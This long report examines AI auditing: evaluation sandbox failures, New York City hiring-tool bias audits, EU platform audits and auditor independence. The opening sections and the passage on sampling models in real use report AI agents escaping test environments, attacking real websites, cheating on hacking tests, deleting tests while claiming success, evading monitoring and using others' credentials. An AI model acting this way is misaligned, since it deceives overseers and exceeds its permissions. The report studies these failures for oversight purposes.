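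According to a commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs, and there were three cases. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything until the company told them.

OpenAI disclosed a similar failure in an evaluation with Irregular, a security firm. The test environment was supposed to be isolated but could reach the internet, and the model attacked a real website as though it were part of the exercise. Irregular later said that its customers' disclosures all went back to a fault in a single test scenario. One supplier's mistake had therefore affected several companies' results.

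In a more serious case in July, experimental agents got around the restrictions in OpenAI's own test environment and reached systems outside it, according to the company's account in eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. This affected parts of OpenAI's infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The problem here was that the agents defeated an environment OpenAI had intended to contain them, not that someone had got a setting wrong.

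An auditor who relied on the word of the companies or their suppliers would have wrongly reported that these tests ran in isolation. The results are also hard to interpret. A model that attacks a real website after its instructions have described everything as a simulation isn't necessarily willing to attack one knowingly. But if it has learned to assume that every target is fictional, it could be dangerous when a target is real.

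A faulty environment can also change a score. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the test software for answers. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) gives the sample as five models with 475 runs each. If a model finds the answer online, its score doesn't show whether it could have solved the task itself. Such cheating usually makes a model look more capable, which tends to cause a false alarm on a test of dangerous abilities. On a test of something useful, such as finding security flaws before criminals do, it could make a poor system pass.

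Asking the models about their cheating didn't help much, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. UK AISI reads transcripts by hand, with help from a monitoring model, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has affected its published results. It acknowledges that detecting cheating may become harder as models improve. One of its tests was misconfigured and impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and set off a security alert when it tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems.

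SC Media's commentary argues that evaluators should keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the environment, the actual network access and the active safeguards. If the supplier later finds a fault, it can tell each customer which results to discard. Evaluators should also have to warn customers about a fault in shared infrastructure, even if they discovered it during somebody else's test. This is sensible and fairly cheap, but the record is useful only after someone has noticed the fault, so it wouldn't have protected the organisations that the models reached.

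An auditor can also try to escape the test environment before the test begins. That should catch an ordinary configuration mistake, but it is less likely to catch a flaw that nobody knows about, especially if the model is better at finding flaws than the auditor is.

### Should auditors sample models in real use?

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that test environments "cannot be trusted alone". He thinks auditors also need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't expect them to be looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote its study of user identity, isn't convinced that having people review random interactions is the answer. "It doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen," he said.

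Chiodo's approach is close to how the West Virginia researchers caught Volkswagen. It has also worked on AI systems, including in a study from Steinhardt's own lab. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which coding agents did ordinary work for real users, so there was no test for the agents to recognise. In about 2% of sessions the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it seriously evaded monitoring. One agent reported that it had converted a set of software tests when it had deleted one that it couldn't convert.

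But the West Virginia researchers already knew which gas to measure, and Zhang already knew which kinds of misbehaviour to count. A reviewer who reads random sessions without knowing what to look for could easily miss a new kind of failure, and a very rare one probably won't be in the sample. Sampling also works only if people are using the model. An auditor who must report before release can examine only the developer's internal use, if the developer allows it.

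Deliberate searching is better for finding new problems. OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to look for failures in its models. According to Infobae, these agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that were in their way and inventing records without telling the user. But this search is also a test, so a model that recognises it may behave differently.

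The two methods can support each other. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after it caused incidents inside the company, then built new tests from the failures it had seen. It reports that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. After the Hugging Face incident, it also built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked something outside the permitted target 48% of the time, and OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra never did. A model that recognised the test could also score zero, so the result needs checking against what Astra does in real use.

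Steinhardt's objection still applies to the first time a problem appears, since OpenAI could build these tests only after something had gone wrong. This may be tolerable for the hiring tool, because a vendor that finds unfair rankings in its records can correct the tool and reconsider the applicants. But an audit for the catastrophic risks that the Illinois act covers is supposed to prevent even the first incident.

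## What have AI audits found so far?

Employers in New York City have had to publish bias audits since July 2023, and the largest online platforms published their first audits under an EU law at the end of 2024. Public auditors have examined algorithms that governments use, and a few outsiders have reviewed frontier developers with the developers' agreement. These auditors have found a lot of missing documentation and some faults. Hardly anyone has tested whether the audits made the systems less harmful.

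### Missing audits in New York City

Two months after Local Law 144 took effect, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found only five companies that had published audit results. That autumn, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool. Only 11 employers had published both.

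The search couldn't show that any particular employer had broken the law, although the results look like mass lawbreaking. Under the city's rules, an employer needs an audit only if it relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If two employers buy the same hiring tool, one that ranks applicants by the tool's score alone needs an audit, but one that counts the score for 45% and a recruiter's rating for 55% doesn't. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

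A missing audit could therefore mean that the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, is still looking for an auditor, or has an unfavourable audit it is keeping private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 267 the law covered, so the compliance rate could be 70% (if it covered 20) or 7% (if it covered 200).

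Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city but still used them elsewhere. The sample came mainly from firms that hire Cornell University graduates. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent by email.

Several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post it. The clients' lawyers may have advised this because the city's fines for one continuing violation total at most about $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant win a lawsuit that costs the employer much more. Before the students began their search, one employer took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The published audits are therefore probably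 not a fair sample of the tools in use.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits*. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386.

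The two results conflict less than they seem to. The 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues examined contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and scattered at random, about half of all reports that size will contain at least one. Low ratios also occur by chance when groups are small, so the 53% doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate.

The audits' biggest weakness was missing data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered those whose race or sex was known. Suppose a tool shortlists 45% of men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.89. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 40 out of 150 and the ratio would be 0.59. If they were all women it shortlisted, the ratio would be 1.33.

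Gerchick and colleagues applied this test to the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. They found that the true value could be below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. They acknowledge that applicants with missing data are unlikely to all come from one group. Under a milder assumption, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits did not measure the tool's behaviour. The city allows "test data" when an employer has too few past applications, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor generated the scores with a random-number function. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so such an audit will usually find no bias even if the tool is biased.

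Auditors made mistakes even in simple calculations. Under the city's definition, an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did, because auditors had chosen different comparison groups.

Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 auditors and other experts about how this happened. The law binds employers, but the vendors often hold the data, and some refused to share it or cited confidentiality agreements. One auditor said the city gave almost no guidance on sampling, so anyone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". One client with no data on applicants' sex assumed that half of them were men. Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime, and blamed industry lobbying for narrowing the definition of a covered tool.

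### Who checked the employers?

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law in the first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection looked at the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Even if several of the 17 were harmless, the city missed most of the violations visible in the published audits.

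The department relied mainly on complaints from the public and received very few, possibly in part because people couldn't get through. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Applicants who don't know that software scored them also wouldn't know to complain. The department had an agreement for technical help from the city's technology office but didn't consistently use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*).

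The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including training staff to handle complaints and asking employers to demonstrate their tools. The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a larger budget and staff. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts tougher enforcement and lists algorithmic decisions among the commissioner's early priorities.

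Connecticut passed a law on automated hiring tools in 2026 that takes effect in October 2027. Cunningham and Witt trace its framework to laws such as New York's, but it requires notices to applicants rather than bias audits, New York's main requirement. An employer that tests its tool anyway can offer the results as evidence if someone sues it for discrimination.

### The EU's audits of online platforms

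The EU's Digital Services Act avoids the problem of null compliance because the public can see which services owe an audit report. The European Commission publishes a list of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the company behind each one must pay for an independent audit every year. All 19 services on the original list published an audit report in 2024. Temu and XNXX.com, which the Commission added later, had not published theirs by December 2025.

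The audits cover all of each platform's duties under the act, from handling complaints to running its recommender system, the software that chooses which posts or videos each user sees. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025).

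According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026), every report from the first round of Digital Services Act audits except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. But a platform can get a negative overall opinion for failing a few duties out of dozens. Only 11% of the first-round opinions on individual duties were negative, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

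Auditors' criticism was most specific where the act set specific requirements. They could count late replies to complaints, missing labels on advertisements and untranslated terms of service, but they had much more trouble with duties that required a judgement about software.

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors had handled the same three duties at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One duty forbids platforms to target advertisements using the profile of a user they know "with reasonable certainty" to be under 18. Meta and YouTube both passed. Meta's auditors accepted the age each user had stated, so a 14-year-old who had entered 20 would count as an adult. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had checked "with reasonable accuracy" that the platform could tell minors from adults, but the public report gave no method or accuracy figure.

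TikTok's auditors were more candid about the recommender system. They wrote that they couldn't get enough evidence on all the changes TikTok had made to it to tell whether users' settings had worked all year, and they gave a negative conclusion. Across the four reports, Solarova and colleagues noticed that auditors who admitted the limits of their work gave negative conclusions, while unsupported claims passed. The researchers saw only the public versions, so YouTube's auditors may have had evidence that they kept confidential. Even so, a reader who compared the results would have misjudged which auditor to trust.

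Auditors mostly examined records and settings, although the duties concern how software behaves. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of the reasons TikTok gives for recommending a video. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that TikTok offers explanations would have missed that these were false.

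Solarova and colleagues want auditors to simulate users instead. A tester could set up accounts for imaginary 15-year-olds with different interests and check whether they see different advertisements. But small choices, such as how long each account stays online, can change the result, and platforms change their software so often that the findings quickly go out of date.

### Duties without a benchmark

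The act's most ambitious duties are also its vaguest. Each platform must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" it creates, for example to elections, public health and fundamental rights. Nobody had established how good an assessment had to be or how much a platform had to reduce the risks.

Albert read all 19 first-round reports and found that most auditors had dealt with this by checking procedures. They checked whether the platform had a documented process, whether it had matched each risk with a countermeasure, and whether the paperwork fitted the act. Their recommendations were also about procedure. Platforms must carry out an extra assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks, and the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when to do one. None of them named a feature that should have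 triggered an assessment, because they would have had to decide what "critical" meant.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires effective measures, but without an outside criterion for effectiveness, the auditors fell back on the platforms' own. They therefore assessed compliance with those criteria rather than whether the measures were adequate. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises auditors for being reluctant to interpret the law, but credits some reports with at least disclosing the benchmarks that platforms had set for themselves.

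Auditors also withheld opinions where the Commission was already investigating. A trade group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG advised its members to do this in many such cases, because the Commission might have evidence that the auditor hadn't seen. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok therefore received no opinion on their main risk duties in the first round. The advice is defensible as professional caution, but it left the public without an outside assessment of the platforms that worried the regulator most.

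Only FTI Consulting, which audited X, gave negative opinions on the risk duties. It found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation and advertising contributed to the risks. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but never produced it. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's open investigation, and hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit. BDO gave no conclusion on the matters the Commission was investigating.

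### The second round

The second round of reports appeared at the end of 2025. According to KPMG's count, 19 of 23 services again received a negative overall opinion, but the share of negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6%. The changes varied widely by duty.

| What the platform must do | Negative opinions, first round | Negative opinions, second round |
|---|---|---|
| All duties together | 11% | 6% |
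| Avoid manipulative design | About 26% | 5% |
| Explain its recommender system and let users adjust it | 13% to 25%, depending on the duty | 0% |
| Publish full figures on content moderation | 31% | 22% |
| Tell people promptly what it decided about content they reported | 15% | 43% |
| Give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", which are approved specialist organisations | 0% | 23% |

The fall to 6% is the best sign so far that mandatory audits change what companies do. A platform that fails an audit against a published list of duties knows what to fix, and many platforms apparently made the fixes. For example, KPMG reports that most services now disclose the main factors behind their recommendations, though they often don't explain how much weight each factor has.

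But one service accounts for about five percentage points on any single duty, so the drop in manipulative design amounts to roughly four platforms. Four services were also new in the second round. The percentages for all duties together leave out cases where the auditor gave no opinion, which happened for about 18% of services on the main risk duties. KPMG is one of the auditors, and the improvement could also have come from auditors becoming more lenient. The rise to 43% could mean that platforms had become slower to inform people or that auditors had tested more thoroughly.

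The Commission's enforcement doesn't settle the matter either. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, but it had opened that investigation in 2023, before any audit existed. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined how the first 19 audits verified the platforms' transparency practices and reports significant challenges in that verification.

### Auditors with legal powers and no client

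The New York State Comptroller found problems that the city had missed, partly because the Comptroller's staff had no reason to overlook them. The city wasn't paying for the review and couldn't cancel it. National audit offices are independent in the same way, and some have examined algorithms directly.

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the Dutch government's spending and performance, published a set of questions for auditing algorithms, covering governance, data and models, privacy and security. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it applied them to nine systems in use, including one that the police used to predict where crimes would occur. Three met all the basic requirements, while the other six exposed the government to risks including poor control over the software's performance, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access.

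The review covered only nine systems, too few to estimate what share of government algorithms have faults. It is valuable for its method. The Court chose the systems, applied the same criteria to each and published the failures, so an agency couldn't withhold a bad result as a New York employer could. The review didn't cover private companies, although some public algorithms come from private suppliers.

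The Court's follow-up suggests that the lesson spread slowly. In 2024 it surveyed 70 government bodies and counted 433 AI systems. The bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of them. In 2023, New York's Comptroller audited how the city's agencies governed their use of AI. City & State (2026) reports that a later check found progress, but that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal process for handling the public's concerns.

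### Voluntary reviews of frontier developers

No law has yet produced an audit of a frontier developer, so companies have agreed to every review so far. Outside testers also contribute results to the reports that accompany new models, but few outsiders have published a judgement on a company's own safety case or internal controls. METR carried out the seven best-documented reviews from 2025 and 2026. Three assessed Anthropic's own reports on the risks of its models, and a fourth was the three-week attack on the company's internal monitoring and security systems. The *Frontier Risk Report* covered AI agents inside four companies, and the November 2026 investigation measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In October 2026, METR also reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

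Five of the seven concern only Anthropic, so readers know much more about its safety arguments than about any other company's, and they rely on one organisation's judgement for that knowledge. The record includes nothing on the companies that declined to take part.

The first review had the clearest effect, leading Anthropic to correct its account of how it had trained Opus 4. Other criticism had less effect. For example, Anthropic kept using staff surveys as evidence after METR objected to them.

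Timing also limited what the reviews could achieve. Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 had already been released when METR published its conclusions about them, and the four companies' agents were already in use. A review at that stage can lead a company to correct a claim or repair a monitor, but it comes too late to stop the release.

### Have audits reduced harm?

Researchers have good evidence on whether AI audits are carried out, some on whether companies change their documents or procedures in response, a little on whether the systems then behave differently, and almost none on whether fewer people suffer harm as a result.

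Nobody can tell whether New York's law has reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues say they can't, because they don't know which employers use covered tools or what the ratios were before the law. Gerchick and colleagues found reports for both 2023 and 2024 in 13 of their 25 first-year cases. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the 2023 reports, and others mixed old data with new, so a better ratio in 2024 might reflect a different sample. The employer that stopped using its tools for city jobs did change its behaviour, but the law doesn't require anyone to measure the bias of the recruiters who presumably took over.

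Some of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed were more hopeful. One said that an audit had given a client its first single document describing its AI system, which helped staff discuss how the company should use it. Another described clients who were reluctant to share data until the first results showed a problem, and then gave full access. These accounts come from people who sell audits and concern clients who chose to buy one, but they suggest that some employers learned something new.

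In the EU, auditors' opinions improved in the second round, but Liberties, a European civil liberties network, compared the platforms' own risk reports from the two rounds and found "no meaningful evolution" in how they described and addressed threats to civic discourse and elections. These findings are compatible, because a platform can fix its notices and settings within a year, and an auditor will record the fix, even if the platform treats the larger risks as it did before. One of the auditors, KPMG, saw limited evidence that recent corrections to the handling of illegal content would last.

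The strongest case of an audit connected to a remedy comes from the Netherlands. From 2012 to 2023, the government's student-finance agency used an algorithm that gave students risk scores to help decide whom to investigate for misusing grants. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes an audit covering more than 250,000 students, which found differences between students of Dutch origin and those with a non-European migration background. Earlier investigations had found the same pattern, and in 2024 the government set aside €61 million for compensation. However, the agency had already stopped using the algorithm, so the audit came too late to protect the students who had been wrongly put under suspicion.

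*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) examined audits across the field, including those by regulators, journalists, academics and consultants, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. An audit's findings lead to accountability only when someone has the power and motive to act on them. In the Dutch case, the government could pay compensation itself, but a New York applicant who finds a ratio of 0.6 on an employer's website still has to bring a lawsuit.

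Researchers may never have evidence of how many catastrophes audits of frontier models have prevented, because the reviews concern events that haven't happened. They could track smaller outcomes, such as how many vulnerabilities a company fixed after a review, how quickly it fixed them and whether the next reviewer found the same ones.

For hiring tools, a proper test of whether audits help is feasible. A city could choose 200 employers that use a covered tool, require a random half to have an audit this year and the other half next year, and compare the two groups' shortlisting rates before the second group is audited. The test would need large samples, and every employer would have to hand over its records, including those not yet audited. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) takes a smaller step by ordering a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect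 employees. That study could measure the tools' effects, but finding out whether audits help would still require a separate comparison.

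## Can auditors be independent of the companies that pay them?

The best evidence of what changes when a company no longer chooses and pays its own auditor comes from economists' randomised trial of pollution audits. No city has yet run such a trial of AI audits.

Since 1996, a court order has required many polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measures the factory's emissions and reports them to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory traditionally picked its own auditor and negotiated the fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative on 473 factories over two years. They chose about half of the factories at random and made four changes there:

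- They assigned each factory an auditor by lot.
- They paid every auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for readings that agreed with the engineers'.

The other factories went on hiring their own auditors, who mostly reported what the factories wanted. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of their readings falsely showed a factory to be within the law. The reform cut that rate to roughly 6%. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives.

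Emissions at the reformed factories then fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread between factories, with most of the fall coming from the worst polluters. Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

### What would carry over to AI

Bias audits of hiring tools are much like Gujarat's pollution audits. In both, there are many clients, the result is a number, and a second auditor with the same records can recalculate it. Suppose 200 vendors each pay $20,000 a year into a pool run by the city, which randomly assigns each vendor an auditor and pays $18,000 per audit. That leaves $400,000, enough for a second auditor to repeat 22 of the 200 audits. Vendors couldn't shop for a lenient auditor, and an auditor who picked rows of data to favor a vendor would run a real risk of being caught.

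Frontier AI is a harder case, partly because there are so few clients. Suppose a company will drop any auditor who reports an unwelcome result. An auditor with n equally valuable clients loses one fee by telling the truth. If it lies, it keeps that fee, but there is a probability q that a re-check will expose the lie and cost it all n clients. Honesty pays better when q is greater than 1/n. The regulator therefore needs to re-check more than one audit in 30 if the auditor has 30 clients, but more than one in four if it has only four, which is expensive when a single audit costs $1 million.

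Assigning auditors at random removes the company's power to drop them, but it works less well in a small market. If only three firms can audit a frontier developer, the firm chosen this year has a one-in-three chance of being assigned the same developer next year, and it may want to stay on good terms with the developer to get other work in the meantime.

Re-checks would also catch less in AI audits than in pollution audits. An engineer can take another sample from the same chimney, and a second AI auditor can rerun a biology test or compare the dates on test results and release approvals. But no instrument measures whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, so if two assessors disagree about that, a regulator can't easily tell whether one is biased. An evaluator can also favour a client without reporting anything false, by asking an easier question or describing a serious problem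 mildly, and a re-check of the figures wouldn't detect this.

### Enron and the PIP implants

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron from 1985 until Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, say that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

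Yet Enron brought in less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. By the reasoning above, Andersen should never have risked its reputation for one client among thousands. But the partner in charge of the Enron account and his Houston office had far more to lose from Enron's departure than the firm as a whole did. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and its clients left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. So an auditor's size and reputation don't guarantee its independence if the people making the judgement depend on one client.

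Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, requires a committee of the board, rather than the managers, to hire the auditor, and limits how long one partner may lead a company's audits.

The second case is closer to the EU's AI Act because it involved a notified body, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, paid TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system. But PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had given the implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide.

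TÜV Rheinland's auditors usually announced their visits, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the industrial gel. The auditors examined procedures and records but didn't test the implants. TÜV Rheinland says that PIP deceived it. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies didn't have to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records unless they had evidence that something was wrong. A French appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

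A certifier paid by the government would also have missed PIP's fraudulent gel if it had announced its visits and never opened an implant. But payment may have affected how thoroughly the certifier inspected PIP, since manufacturers could choose among dozens of notified bodies and had little reason to pick one that made surprise visits. The EU now requires notified bodies to make surprise visits to medical device manufacturers at least once every five years, so a certifier no longer stands out for making them.

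### The fear of losing access

A frontier AI evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but companies give it access to their models and free tokens (units of model use), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer that withdrew this support would damage METR's work.

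Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the California State Assembly, says evaluators have told her of AI companies, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in," according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. She asked what the evaluators were leaving out to keep their access and contracts. NPR also describes the relationship as lopsided, with no uniform rules for evaluators to rely on when they deal with the companies.

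This is second-hand evidence, and it doesn't show that any evaluator has softened a finding. METR has published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, and in October 2026 Anthropic gave METR more access. But self-censorship would be hard to detect, because readers can't see the criticisms that a report's writers decided not to make or the questions they never asked.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account and says it is committed to working with outside assessors.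 Whichever account is right, employees who have heard about the dismissals may be less frank in interviews with auditors, who may not realize it.

### Shared funders and former colleagues

The broadest criticism of AI evaluators' independence concerns where their money and staff come from. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations that includes METR and Transluce. It describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and whose donors have given heavily to AI safety.

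One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, an organisation that writes AI standards. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, and directed AI grants at the philanthropic adviser Longview. Another example is a METR board member who also advised Transluce at its founding. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would react if oil companies' investors funded the charities that funded the companies' inspectors.

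He applies a test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which says staff should imagine publishing every detail of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. The test is good because it concerns whether the public has reason to rely on the auditor, and even honest people can fail it. But it has no fixed answer, and METR applies it to itself.

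These ties could bias evaluators in more than one direction. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer reports that reassure customers. A donor who gives money to prevent an AI catastrophe might prefer alarming ones, and might care less about a hiring tool that marks down older applicants. Bak-Coleman made the map of connections with a lot of help from AI and invited corrections, and it is not exhaustive. It shows that the connections exist, but not that they changed any finding. The connections are still a problem for a field that asks the public to trust its judgement on material the public can't see.

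### The forum's standard and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, has its own rules on independence. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the forum published them on 4 December 2025 in AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. AEF-1 sets two main conditions on independence, besides its rules on access, publication and fees that depend on results. The company that provides the system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator (section 2.2), and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest (section 2.4). One item on its checklist is whether any of the evaluation staff also work for the provider or its direct competitors.

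After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved in the forum pointed him to AEF-1. He responded on 3 December with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which argues that the standard leaves large gaps.

**Past and future jobs.** The checklist asks about simultaneous employment, so an evaluator who recently left the company, or who hopes to join it, can truthfully answer "no". Bak-Coleman gives three cases. One person on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. A co-author of Transluce's evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI. A researcher credited in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, had recently left the company. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

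AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar a competitor of the audited company from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in the AI research company Goodfire in 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire only to disclose it.

AEF-1 mentions shares held by a spouse or dependant, but Bak-Coleman thinks it is too lenient about other relatives, friends and colleagues. He imagines an evaluator who has given his shares to his sister, assesses the company she runs, and then takes a well-paid job there. He also objects that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the standard can't stop a company from using the promise of future access to influence a current evaluation.

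The first criticism is the strongest, because the forum could fix the problem by adding one question to the checklist. His own evidence shows that some evaluators already go further than the checklist requires, since he learned about the job talks from the disclosures in METR's report. The criticism about future access is correct, but it doesn't really identify a fault in the document, since no disclosure form can give an evaluator a legal right to return.

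The forum has since asked for more in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), which more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed. It says frontier companies should not own or govern the organisations they embed, or have other significant business with them. Evaluators should be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and have funding that would continue after an unflattering report. The letter also recommends embedding several organisations and letting them publish their disagreements. That would make it harder for one friendly evaluator to shield a company from criticism, but the letter doesn't bind the companies.

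### Bans on financial ties

Illinois's act and the FRONTIER Act bill both rely on bans to keep compliance auditors independent. The bill text that the U.S. House of Representatives received in July would bar a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making the fee depend on the audit's results. The audit report would have to list the personnel involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

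These bans would stop the most obvious conflicts of interest. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, Goodfire couldn't audit Anthropic. Goodfire could still audit OpenAI, because the ban covers only ties between an auditor and its own client. The bill doesn't define "financial interest", so regulators or courts would have to decide whether the term covers free tokens, or donations from a foundation whose founder owns shares in the developer.

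The larger weakness is that auditors want repeat business. A developer can pay the full fee for a damning report, comply with the law and hire someone else next year. Arthur Andersen's fee didn't formally depend on approving Enron's accounts either, but Andersen had a reason to please Enron because Enron could replace it.

The bill is stricter about independent verification organisations, which would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate. An applicant would have to demonstrate its independence from the whole AI industry, report its sources of funding and check its staff and leaders for ties. It could lose its licence if its independence later weakened. The lead assessor would certify in each report that the organisation had no conflicts of interest. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether these organisations were independent and what threatened their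 independence.

Regulators might struggle to apply the industry-wide test. A loose reading would change little, while a strict one could exclude evaluators whose donors made their money in AI, along with many of the people who know how frontier models work.

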